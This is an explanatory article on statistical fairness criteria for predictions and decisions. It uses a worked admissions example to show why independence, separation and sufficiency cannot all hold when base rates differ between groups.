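# Why independence, separation and sufficiency cannot all hold when base rates differ

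## The three criteria and the idea of a base rate

Independence, separation and sufficiency are three statistical criteria for judging whether a prediction, or a decision based on one, treats groups alike. Independence holds when the decision selects the same share of every group. Separation holds when the decision's error rates are the same in every group. Sufficiency holds when people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. People apply the criteria to lending, hiring, university admissions, medical tests and bail. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, no procedure can meet all three criteria, even though each seems like something a fair procedure should meet.

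Psychologists who studied school and employment tests proposed versions of the three criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, and some noticed that these versions conflicted. Computer scientists took up the subject after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. Researchers have since proposed dozens of criteria. The "Classification" chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) sorts them into three families by the quantity each equalizes.

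### Target, score, decision and group

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a training course, 1,000 from each of two groups, and the admissions office wants to take those who would complete it. The target, Y, is 1 (positive) for an applicant who would complete the course and 0 (negative) for one who would not. The sensitive attribute, A, is the applicant's group. It might be sex, race, or a combination of characteristics, since A can have a separate value for each combination.

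The office does not know Y when it has to choose. It knows features of each applicant, such as school marks and work history. A person or a model uses these to produce a score, R, which estimates how likely completion is. The decision is the yes-or-no choice that follows. Often the office sets a threshold and admits everyone who scores above it.

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the target is positive. In group 1, 500 of the 1,000 applicants would complete the course, and in group 2, 200 of the 1,000 would, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. These rates describe the applicants before anyone scores them, so the choice of score does not change them. The rates could differ because of unequal schooling, the cost of childcare, or a faulty record of who finishes.

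The score in this example has just two values, "high" and "low". Of the applicants with a high score, 80% would complete the course, and of those with a low score 5% would, in both groups. Group 1 has 600 high scorers and group 2 has 200. That fixes everything else:

| | Would complete (Y = 1) | Would not complete (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, high score | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Group 1, low score | 20 | 380 | 400 |
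| Group 2, high score | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Group 2, low score | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Dividing the eight counts in the middle columns by 2,000 gives the joint distribution of group, score and target, which is the share of the population in each combination of the three. Anyone who has the joint distribution can check all three criteria without knowing how the score works or what the office intended. Barocas and colleagues point out that describing people this way assumes the prediction does not alter the outcome. The assumption fails if, for example, a warning that a student may drop out leads a college to help that student, who then stays. In the training-course example, Y means "would complete if admitted", so the office's choice does not change it.

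### The four-cell table

If the office admits the high scorers and rejects the rest, each applicant falls into one of four cells. A true positive is someone whom the office admits and who would complete the course. A false positive gets in but would not complete it. A false negative would have completed it but is turned away, and a true negative is a rejected applicant who would not have finished. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, arrange the cells in a square with the rates along its margins, more or less like this:

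| | Target positive | Target negative | Rate along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision positive** | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) | Positive predictive value: TP / (TP + FP) |
| **Decision negative** | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) | False omission rate: FN / (FN + TN) |
| **Rate down the column** | True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | |

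The rates along the rows are calculated among people who received the same decision, such as the share of admitted people who would complete the course. The rates down the columns are calculated among people with the same outcome, such as the share of people who would complete the course who were admitted. The selection rate and the base rate use the whole table. The selection rate is (TP + FP) divided by the total number of people, and the base rate is (TP + FN) divided by the same total.

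Much confusion in this subject comes from mixing up row rates, which are shares of the people given a particular prediction, with column rates, which are shares of the people who actually have or lack the trait. If a medical test flags all 10 of the sick people in a town and 10 of its 1,000 healthy people, its false positive rate is 1%, which is a column rate. But half of the people it flags are healthy, so its positive predictive value, a row rate, is only 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry makes this mistake when it defines the false positive rate as a share of those predicted to have the trait. That share is the false discovery rate, or one minus the positive predictive value.

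The word "positive" is also neutral and can refer to a good or bad outcome. In lending, analysts often code default as the positive outcome, in which case a false positive is a reliable borrower whom the bank refuses. In the training-course example, a false positive is an applicant who gets a place but does not finish.

### Independence and conditional independence

Two quantities are independent, written with the symbol ⊥, if knowing one doesn't change the chances of the other. In the training-course example, group and target are dependent because the chance of completion is 50% for an applicant in group 1 and 20% for one in group 2. When the target is yes-or-no, group and target are dependent exactly when the base rates differ.

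Two quantities are conditionally independent if they are independent within each group that shares the same value of a third quantity. For example, shoe size and vocabulary are dependent among schoolchildren overall, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but they are nearly independent among children of exactly the same age. Independence given age is written shoe size ⊥ vocabulary | age, where the bar means "given". All three fairness criteria are statements of this kind about R, A and Y.

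### The three criteria

**Independence** (R ⊥ A) means that the score has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal selection rates. It is also called demographic parity or statistical parity. It reflects the complaint that one group is admitted, given loans or jailed more often than another, which a person can make without any view about the target, such as who would have finished the course. Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the target out. One decision, such as release from custody, may be better for the person whatever the outcome. The outcome may be badly measured or not observed at all. Or one may think the link between group and outcome is itself unjust, even when it is recorded correctly.

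In the training-course example, independence fails by a wide margin, since 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 score high. The office could satisfy independence by admitting 400 people from each group, but the criterion would also hold if it chose 400 applicants carefully from one group and drew 400 by lot from the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also object that independence rules out a perfect predictor, which here would admit exactly the 500 people in group 1 and the 200 in group 2 who would complete the course.

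**Separation**, R ⊥ A | Y, requires the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. The score can still differ between groups overall, but only as far as the outcomes do. For decisions, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues introduced separation under the name equalized odds, and they call equality of true positive rates alone equal opportunity. Someone might object to a violation by saying, "I would have finished, and people like me in the other group got in more often than people like me in mine." Mitchell and colleagues accordingly link separation to the viewpoint of the people whom the decision affects. A violation means that the burden of mistakes falls unequally on the groups. Perfect prediction always satisfies separation because it makes no mistakes.

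A weaker version of separation for scores compares only averages. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that positives have the same average score in both groups ("balance for the positive class") and that negatives do as well ("balance for the negative class"). Any score that satisfies separation satisfies both conditions, but a score can satisfy both without satisfying separation, because two distributions can have the same average and still differ.

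**Sufficiency** is Y ⊥ A | R, which is separation with the score and the outcome exchanged. Among people with the same score, the outcome is equally frequent in every group, so knowing the group adds nothing to the prediction. For decisions, sufficiency means equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates, the two rates along the rows. It addresses the complaint that a score means different things for different groups, as when an 8 out of 10 signals a likely success in group 1 and an even chance in group 2. It takes the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who sees scores but not outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if people with the same score have different chances depending on their group, whoever uses the score has a clear incentive to treat them differently.

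Sufficiency for decisions is most often called predictive parity, a term writers use in two senses. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use it to mean that both positive and negative predictive values are equal across groups. Mitchell and colleagues use it to mean equal positive predictive value alone, which is the sense to assume unless a writer says otherwise.

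The score in the training-course example meets sufficiency. Among high scorers, 480 of 600 in group 1 and 160 of 200 in group 2 would complete the course, which is 80% in each group. Among low scorers, 20 of 400 in group 1 and 40 of 800 in group 2 would complete it, which is 5% in each. An office that admits the high scorers therefore has the same positive predictive value for both groups. This does not guarantee equal error rates, which are calculated down the columns.

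The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that separation and sufficiency can both be defended by the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Under separation, like cases are people with the same outcome, and under sufficiency they are people with the same score.

### Calibration and sufficiency

A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group a who score r, a share r are positive. The score can then be read as a probability in each group. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, gives the example of a predicted risk of 15%, which must mean 15% for both white and Black defendants, not 17% for white defendants and 13% for Black defendants.

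Calibration within groups implies sufficiency, because if the share of positives at score r equals r in every group, that share is the same in every group. A sufficient score can fail to be calibrated only because of how its values are labelled. The training-course score is not calibrated because "high" and "low" are not numbers, but relabelling "high" as 0.80 and "low" as 0.05 makes it calibrated.

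The same argument works for any score that satisfies sufficiency. Pick a group a, and let ℓ(r) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a), the share of positives among members of that group who score r. By sufficiency, ℓ(r) is the same for every group. Replace each score r with ℓ(r). If several old scores receive the same new label q, each of them had a share q of positives in every group, so the share is still q after pooling. The new score is therefore calibrated within groups. This is why many writers use "sufficiency" and "calibration within groups" as synonyms, and why a score on a scale from 1 to 10 can satisfy sufficiency even though it cannot be a probability.

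Neither property makes a score good. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, point out that a score can be perfectly calibrated even if it depends only on a person's group. In the training-course example, such a score would be 0.5 for everyone in group 1 and 0.2 for everyone in group 2.

If a score satisfies independence or separation, so does any decision made by applying one threshold to it. Sufficiency does not carry over in this way, as Benger and Ligett stress. Suppose a finer score divided the high band into people with a 90% chance of completing the course and people with a 60% chance, and the office admitted both. If two thirds of those admitted from group 1 have the 90% chance, 80% of them will complete the course. If only a quarter of those admitted from group 2 have it, 67.5% will. Each score still implies the same chance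 of completion in both groups, but admission does not, because the mix of scores above the threshold differs. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, treats equal positive predictive value after a cutoff as a consequence of sufficiency (which she calls test fairness), but in general it does not follow. It does follow when there are only two score values, because everyone above the threshold then has the same score.

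### Why learning tends to produce sufficiency

Most predictive models come from a procedure that minimizes average error on past cases and includes no fairness condition. If the procedure works perfectly, each person's score is the share of positives among people with the same features x, P(Y = 1 | X = x). Such a score is calibrated for the whole population and for any group that the features identify. People in the group who score 0.3 may have different combinations of features, but the share of positives is 0.3 for each combination, so it is also 0.3 for all of them together.

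Real models satisfy sufficiency only approximately, and Liu and colleagues proved a bound on how far off they can be. The sufficiency gap is the average difference, over all people, between the share of positives at a person's score and the share at that score within the person's own group. For squared error, the gap is at most 4√ε, where ε is the amount by which the model's average squared error exceeds that of the best possible score based on both the features and the group. If ε is 0.0001, the gap is at most 4 percentage points. If ε is 0.01, which would still be a decent model, the bound is 40 points, which guarantees very little. The experimental results are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to census data on 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then divided the scores into tenths and compared the groups within each. Even when the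 model wasn't given gender or race, the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped in every tenth, though overlapping intervals can hide small differences, particularly in small groups. Barocas and colleagues found much the same with a different kind of model on newer census data from California, Texas and Florida.

A model that never sees a person's race can still be calibrated by race, because it can usually infer race from other features. A single website visit is very weak evidence of whether someone is a woman, but a long browsing history contains hundreds of such clues. Together they can be enough to tell, so leaving the group out of the data changes little.

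Sufficiency can fail even for the best possible model when the features do not reveal the group and the group matters to the outcome. Suppose the admissions office had only an entrance test, and that 80% of those who pass it in group 1 would complete the course but only 60% in group 2, perhaps because people in group 2 more often have to leave for paid work. If equal numbers pass in each group, the best score from the test alone is 0.7 for everyone who passes, which is too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined six ways groups can differ, assuming the data represent the population. The best predictor with access to the group satisfied sufficiency in all six. Without the group, sufficiency was assured in only one, where people with the same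 features have the same chance of the outcome whichever group they belong to.

So a model usually satisfies sufficiency without special effort when it is flexible enough, the data are plentiful and the group can be inferred from the features. Requiring sufficiency therefore takes little effort but also changes little. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is an adequate standard only for someone who already expects unconstrained learning to be fair.

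### The conflict

If group and target are dependent, no score or decision can satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together, though each can hold alone. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the simplest cases: a score that is the same for everyone satisfies independence, and a perfect score satisfies separation and sufficiency. For a yes-or-no target with unequal base rates, independence and separation hold together only if the score carries no information about the target. Separation and sufficiency hold together only if prediction is perfect, and independence and sufficiency can never hold together.

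This is a fact about which joint distributions, or tables of counts, can exist, so faster computers, better algorithms or using human decision-makers instead cannot change it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their version applies equally to human decision-makers, and Raghavan makes the same point about judges who set bail without a risk score. An admissions officer who reads every file and never writes down a number still admits some applicants and rejects others in each group, both among those who would complete the course and among those who would not. Those decisions fill the same eight cells, so the same arithmetic applies.

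## Why equal selection rates conflict with the other two criteria

Independence and sufficiency conflict for any score whenever group and target are dependent. Independence and separation conflict under narrower conditions. A decision unrelated to the outcome satisfies both, and an informative decision can sometimes satisfy both when the target has three or more values.

### Independence and sufficiency

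The proof in *Classification* takes one line. It relies on the contraction rule for conditional independence: if A ⊥ R and A ⊥ Y | R, then A ⊥ (Y, R), which means that the group is independent of the score and the outcome taken together. To see why the rule holds, write out the chance that a member of group a has score r and outcome y:

P(R = r, Y = y | A = a) = P(R = r | A = a) × P(Y = y | R = r, A = a)

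Under independence, P(R = r | A = a) is the same for every group. Under sufficiency, so is P(Y = y | R = r, A = a). Their product, P(Y = y, R = r | A = a), is therefore also the same for every group. Summing this product over all scores r gives P(Y = y | A = a), which must then be equal across groups too. This means A ⊥ Y, or equal base rates when the target is yes-or-no. If the base rates differ, at least one of the two criteria must fail.

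A second proof uses average scores. A sufficient score can always be relabelled so that it is calibrated within groups, and relabelling preserves independence because people with the same old score get the same new one. After relabelling, a share r of the people in a group who score r are positive, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. Kleinberg and colleagues sum this over all score values and find that a group's total score equals its number of positives. In the training-course example, with "high" relabelled 0.80 and "low" relabelled 0.05, the total is 600 × 0.80 + 400 × 0.05 = 500 for group 1 and 200 × 0.80 + 800 × 0.05 = 200 for group 2. The average scores therefore equal the base rates, 0.5 and 0.2, but independence would require the two averages to be the same.

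The contraction proof, unlike the averages proof, works for a target with any number of values. The averages proof needs less than full calibration and full independence, because it requires only that each group's average score equal its base rate and that the average scores be equal across groups.

Neither proof depends on how good the score is. Even a perfect predictor fails independence, and a constant score fails sufficiency. The conflict between independence and sufficiency is enough to prove that the three criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ. The other two conflicts help determine which pairs of criteria are still possible.

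### Admitting the same share of each group

Suppose the office adopts a 40% rule, admitting 40% of each group. It takes 400 of the 600 high scorers in group 1, drawn by lot because the score does not distinguish between them. Group 2 has only 200 high scorers, so the office takes all of them and draws another 200 from the low scorers. The rule's positive predictive value is 80% in group 1 and 42.5% in group 2.

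The office could also admit just 200 high scorers from each group, the 20% rule. That equalizes the selection rate at 20% and the positive predictive value at 80%. The expected results of both rules are:

| | Admitted | Of those, would complete | Refused | Of those, would complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% rule, group 1 | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| 40% rule, group 2 | 400 | 170 (42.5%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
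| 20% rule, group 1 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 340 (42.5%) |
| 20% rule, group 2 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |

Under the 40% rule, the office admits 800 people, as many as when it admitted every high scorer. But 490 of them would finish the course, compared with 640 before.

Under the 40% rule, the score still satisfies sufficiency, because a high score means an 80% chance of completion in both groups. The decision satisfies independence. So an office can have both a sufficient score and equal selection rates if it treats equal scores differently depending on the group. This is consistent with the proofs, which rule out a single score, or a single decision, that meets both criteria.

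The 20% rule may look like a counterexample, since it has equal selection rates and predictive parity. But sufficiency also covers the people the office refuses, and there the groups are far apart: 42.5% of those refused in group 1 would have completed the course, against 5% in group 2. The difference had to go somewhere. If s is the selection rate, a group's base rate is

base rate = s × (positive predictive value) + (1 − s) × (false omission rate)

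When both groups have the same selection rate s and the same positive predictive value, the gap in their false omission rates equals the gap in their base rates divided by 1 − s. In this example, the gap is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, the difference between 42.5% and 5%.

Even this partial version has limits. Suppose the office wanted to admit 300 people from each group. In group 2, it would run out of high scorers and have to add 100 low scorers, lowering the positive predictive value to 55%. To match that figure in group 1, it would have to admit 100 low scorers there too and turn away 400 high scorers.

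### Independence and separation

Now suppose that a decision satisfies separation, so the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, a share p of the members are positive, and the decision selects a share TPR of them. The remaining 1 − p are negative, and it selects a share FPR of those. The group's selection rate is therefore

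p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's removes the first term and leaves

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

Both Smola and Smola and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive this formula.

If a rule admits 80% of those who would complete the course and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, it selects 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% of group 1 and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32% of group 2. The 18-point gap is the difference between the rule's two admission rates (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) times the difference between the groups' base rates (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3).

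The office cannot see who would complete the course, but it can reach these rates by admitting applicants at random, with odds that depend on their score and group. In group 1 it admits five sixths of the high scorers and none of the low scorers. On average, this admits 400 of the 500 who would complete and 100 of the 500 who would not. In group 2 it admits 96% of the high scorers and 16% of the low scorers, which on average admits 160 of the 200 who would complete and 160 of the 800 who would not. This works because choosing at random between two rules produces error rates between theirs, as *Classification* explains. The office has to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to apply the right odds.

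The selection gap is zero only if one of the two factors in the formula is zero. If the base rates differ, the other factor must be zero, so TPR = FPR. In both groups, someone who would complete the course then has the same chance of a place as someone who would not, so the decision is unrelated to the outcome. Selecting 40% of all applicants at random would meet this condition. Smola and Smola show that with equal error rates and equal selection rates, the share of mistaken decisions is at least the smaller of the overall shares of positives and negatives. In the example, 35% of all applicants would complete the course, so at least 35% of the decisions are mistakes, and the office could match that minimum by refusing everyone.

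People who would complete the course are more common in group 1, so evidence that someone would complete it is also some evidence that they belong to group 1. A decision that favours people who would complete the course will therefore favour group 1, unless it also favours group 2 among people with the same outcome. Separation rules this out because it requires the decision to select people with the same outcome at the same rate in both groups.

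The 40% rule shows what the push looks like. It admits 64% of those who would complete the course in group 1 and 85% in group 2. Among those who would not complete it, the figures are 16% and 28.75%. Group 2 has the better chance of a place whichever outcome one looks at, and this exactly offsets its lower base rate. Smola and Smola have an identity that splits any selection gap into these parts. For decisions, with the subscripts marking the groups, it reads

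selection gap = p₁ × (TPR₁ − TPR₂) + (1 − p₁) × (FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR₂ − FPR₂)

Under the 40% rule, the first two terms are −10.5 and −6.375 percentage points and the last is +16.875, so the three sum to zero.

Bargh and colleagues make the same point with a graph that has the false positive rate on one axis and the true positive rate on the other. All the ways of selecting 40% of a group lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the group's base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates therefore cross only once, at the point where both rates are 40%, which is the result of selecting by lottery. Unless both groups are at that point, selecting 40% of each gives them different error rates.

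A rule can equalize selection rates and just one of the two error rates across groups. Bargh and colleagues give an invented example in which a bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom are reliable (would repay on time), and 2,000 younger workers, a tenth of whom are. One rule passes 30% of each group and 70% of the reliable borrowers in each, but it passes 10% of the unreliable experienced workers and about 26% of the unreliable younger ones. Another rule passes 35% of each group and 30% of the unreliable borrowers in each, but it passes 45% of the reliable experienced workers and 80% of the reliable younger ones. So someone who cares only about equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates, can have it together with equal selection rates, but the false positive rates then have to differ.

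The argument also covers scores with many values. If "the applicant scores r" replaces "the office selects the applicant", the same subtraction shows that r must be equally common among positives and negatives. If that holds for every r, the score carries no information about the target. A similar result holds for averages. When base rates differ, equal overall average scores are inconsistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' two balance conditions if the average score differs between positives and negatives. Kleinberg and colleagues state the result without that last requirement, which is slightly too strong, because a constant score satisfies all of these conditions.

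This conflict matters for audits that look only at selection rates, often because nobody knows the true outcomes. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to find out, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ before drawing conclusions. If base rates differ and an audit finds equal selection rates, then either the error rates are unequal or the decision is no better than random selection. If it finds unequal selection rates, the error rates may still be equal, as they are under the 80/20 rule. The advice is sound, but the estimate requires data, and an auditor with reliable outcome data could usually calculate the error rates directly.

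### When the target has three values

The proof that independence and separation conflict used the fact that everyone who is not positive is negative. With a third possible outcome it can fail. Suppose another course records whether each student leaves, is still enrolled after a year, or finishes. It has 1,000 day applicants and 1,000 evening applicants, and a rule admits people with a chance that depends only on what their outcome would be:

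| Outcome if admitted | Chance of admission | Day applicants | Evening applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Still enrolled | 0.5 | 200 | 600 |
| Finishes | 1 | 400 | 200 |
| **Number admitted** | | **500** | **500** |

Separation holds because the chance of admission is the same for both groups at every outcome. Independence holds because the rule admits 50% of each group. Yet group and outcome are dependent, and the decision is quite informative about the outcome.

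The differences between the groups cancel. Compared with evening applicants, the share of day applicants is 0.2 higher in the first row, 0.4 lower in the second and 0.2 higher in the third. Multiplying these differences by the chances of admission gives 0, −0.2 and +0.2, which add up to zero. With only two outcomes, if the groups' shares differ, the group with the higher share in one row has a lower share in the other by the same amount, so the sum is zero only if the two chances of admission are equal.

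Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, state the exact condition for a classifier that predicts one of k outcomes. It concerns the k-by-k matrix of the chance of each prediction given each true outcome. When the classifier is informative and group and target are dependent, independence and separation can both hold if and only if the matrix maps every difference between a group's outcome shares and the whole population's to zero, and its rank is at least 2 and at most k − 1. If the rank were 1, the chance of each prediction would be the same whatever the outcome, so the predictions would carry no information. If the rank were k, a group's prediction shares would determine its outcome shares, so groups with different outcome shares would have to have different prediction shares. When k is 2, no rank meets the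 condition, so an informative classifier cannot satisfy both criteria if group and target are dependent.

Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be extremely rare in practice. The differences between groups come from the population, whereas the matrix depends on the model, its training and even the random numbers used in training, so there is no reason for the differences to fit the matrix. This argument is convincing for a model trained in the ordinary way, but less so for a rule designed deliberately, as in the table. The designer would still need a good way to predict all three outcomes.

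Such a rule may also be perverse. In the table, day applicants are more common at both extremes and evening applicants in the middle. Suppose instead that day applicants had better outcomes throughout, with more of them finishing and fewer leaving. Any rule that gave a better chance of admission for each better outcome would then select day applicants at a higher rate. Separation and equal selection rates could still both hold, but only if the rule gave some people with worse outcomes at least as good a chance as people with better ones.

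The conflict can also depend on how finely an auditor records the outcome. Suppose an auditor of the second course records only whether a student finishes. Among those who do not finish, the rule admits 100 of 600 day applicants (17%) and 300 of 800 evening applicants (37.5%). The decisions now violate separation, although they satisfied it when the auditor recorded three outcomes instead of two.

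Merging outcomes can also make gaps between groups look smaller. Grazioso and colleagues trained a model on real data about students who dropped out, were still enrolled or graduated, and compared groups defined by gender and international status. With all three outcomes, the chance of a given prediction for students with the same actual outcome differed between groups by up to 0.61. When they reduced the same model's predictions to one outcome against the rest, the largest difference was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on the outcome they singled out. Part of this drop is expected, because three outcomes produce more differences, and the largest of them is likely to be bigger.

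None of this affects the conflict between independence and sufficiency. The contraction proof never counts the values of the target.

### Features that hide the group

Fair representation learning is meant to address unfairness before anyone trains a model. It transforms each person's features X into new features Z that hide the person's group but keep whatever is useful for prediction. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to Zemel and colleagues, who hoped that any classification algorithm could be made fair by applying it to the transformed data. For instance, a college could publish the transformed features and let each department build its own model.

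If every model built on Z is to have equal selection rates, Z must have the same distribution in both groups, which is independence applied to Z instead of the score. If every such model is to have equal error rates, Z must have the same distribution in both groups among positives and among negatives, which is separation applied to Z. Smola and Smola conclude that if the base rates of a yes-or-no target differ between the groups, features that meet both requirements exactly carry no information about the target.

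The selection-gap formula shows why. A rule that selects the people whose features fall in a given set of values of Z has equal selection rates and equal error rates, so by the formula it selects positives and negatives at the same rate. Since this is true for every set, Z has the same distribution among positives as among negatives. In the training-course example, an office that saw only such features could do no better than choosing at random, however much data it had and however sophisticated its model. Smola and Smola suggest that there are so many methods for learning fair features because they can only approximate their goal.

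The result depends on both requirements and on the target having only two values. With three outcomes, the admission decision in the table above is independent of group both overall and within each outcome, yet it is still informative about the outcome. Even with a two-valued target, a feature that meets only one of the requirements can be useful. For example, the output of the 80/20 rule is independent of group among people with the same outcome, but not overall, because it is informative about who would complete the course.

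Features that hide the group only overall are also possible, but Lechner and colleagues show that the guarantee is fragile. The designer has to know how the original features are distributed in each group. If next year's applicants differ from this year's, a model built on the same features may select the groups at different rates. Only models that give everyone the same answer are sure to have equal selection rates for every possible population.

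Guaranteeing equal error rates is even harder, because error rates depend on what a model is predicting. Suppose the college wants to use one set of features to predict both who will complete the course and who will pay the fees on time, and these outcomes differ for some applicants. Lechner and colleagues prove that, unless the groups have equal base rates for both outcomes, no set of features can allow accurate predictions of both and also ensure that every model built on it has equal error rates across groups for both. This is true even if the applicants are the same people in both cases and the designer knows exactly how their features are distributed.

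## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

Bayes' rule explains why separation and sufficiency conflict, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 (4 to 1) and a chance of 20% means odds of 1/4. For the members of a group who have a particular score,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

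The prior odds are the odds that a group member is positive, before anyone looks at the score. They equal p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a given score occurs among the group's positives as among its negatives. The posterior odds are the odds that a group member with that score is positive.

Under separation, positives have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do negatives, so each score has the same likelihood ratio in both groups. Sufficiency requires each score to have the same posterior odds in both groups. Posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so if base rates differ, the posterior odds differ too, unless the ratio is zero or infinite. The ratio is zero when no positive gets that score and infinite when no negative does. If every score has one of these two ratios, the scores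 distinguish positives from negatives without error. So when the target has two values and base rates differ, separation and sufficiency hold together only if prediction is perfect.

In the training-course example, the prior odds of completing the course are 1 in group 1 and 1/4 in group 2. In both groups, the 80/20 rule admits 80% of those who would complete the course and 20% of those who would not, so admission has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, so 80% of those admitted in group 1 would complete the course, compared with 50% in group 2. Refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so 20% of those refused in group 1 would have completed the course, compared with about 6% in group 2.

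The original score, with its values "high" and "low", is by contrast calibrated but has unequal error rates. A high score means odds of 4 in both groups. Reaching those odds takes a likelihood ratio of 16 in group 2, where the prior odds are 1/4, but only 4 in group 1, where they are 1. In group 2, 80% of completers and 5% of non-completers score high, compared with 96% and 24% in group 1, which gives these ratios. For the low score, the ratio is 4/19 in group 2 and 1/19 in group 1. At both scores, the ratio is four times as large in group 2, which exactly offsets prior odds that are a quarter as large. Members of group 2 therefore need stronger evidence in their favour to get the same score.

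### Predictive values and error rates

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova writes the conflict as an identity that links a group's false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR), positive predictive value (PPV) and base rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from the four-cell table. In a group of N people, pN are positive, and a share 1 − FNR of them receive a positive decision, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR). Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing FP by the number of negatives, (1 − p)N, gives FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR). This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with PPV / (1 − PPV) as the posterior odds and (1 − FNR) / FPR as the likelihood ratio of a positive decision.

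If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the factor that depends on the base rate differs between them, while the factor that depends on PPV is the same. Their false positive rates and false negative rates therefore cannot both be equal. Chouldechova used this to explain why COMPAS had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants.

When the office admits every high scorer, the PPV is 80% in both groups, so (1 − PPV) / PPV is 0.25. The false negative rate is 4% in group 1, where the office refuses 20 of the 500 who would complete the course, and 20% in group 2, where it refuses 40 of 200. The identity gives the false positive rates:

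- Group 1: 1 × 0.25 × 0.96 = 24%
- Group 2: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 5%

Both differences favour group 1. People who would complete the course are five times as likely to be turned away if they are in group 2, and people who would not complete it are almost five times as likely to get a place if they are in group 1.

The office could equalize one error rate and still keep PPV equal. If it admitted only five sixths of group 1's high scorers, chosen at random, the false negative rate would be 20% in both groups and the PPV would stay at 80%. But the false positive rates would be 20% and 5%. When both groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their prior odds, which is 4 to 1 here.

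This result uses only the part of sufficiency that concerns people the decision accepts, so it has more exceptions. Smola and Smola show that equal error rates and equal PPV can hold together despite unequal base rates if the decision has no true positives or no false positives. Suppose a rule admitted half of those who would complete the course in each group and nobody else. Its error rates would be equal across groups, and its PPV would be 100% in both. It would still fail sufficiency, because 250 of the 750 people refused in group 1 would have completed the course (33%), compared with 100 of 900 in group 2 (11%).

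Chouldechova's identity applies to decisions. A calibrated score with many values can still lead to decisions with unequal PPV across groups, as Chouldechova notes in the February 2017 revision of her paper. An office using such a score could therefore make decisions with neither equal PPV nor equal error rates.

### Average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within each group. The other two are balance conditions, which require that positives have the same average score in every group, and that negatives do too.

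The theorem holds even if the designer knows exactly what share of people with each set of features is positive, uses features that reveal the group, and assigns scores partly at random. More data, separate rules for each group and randomization therefore cannot remove the conflict.

As in the earlier proof with average scores, calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of negatives and y the average score of positives. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Since a share 1 − p of the group is negative and a share p is positive,

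(1 − p)x + py = p

Each group's equation describes a line. These lines all pass through the point x = 0, y = 1, and lines for different base rates have different slopes, so they meet nowhere else. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, they can average 0 among negatives and 1 among positives only if every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1.

In the training-course example, with the scores relabelled 0.80 and 0.05, the equations and averages are:

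| | Equation | Average score of negatives (x) | Average score of positives (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | x + y = 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Group 2 | 4x + y = 1 | 0.0875 | 0.65 |

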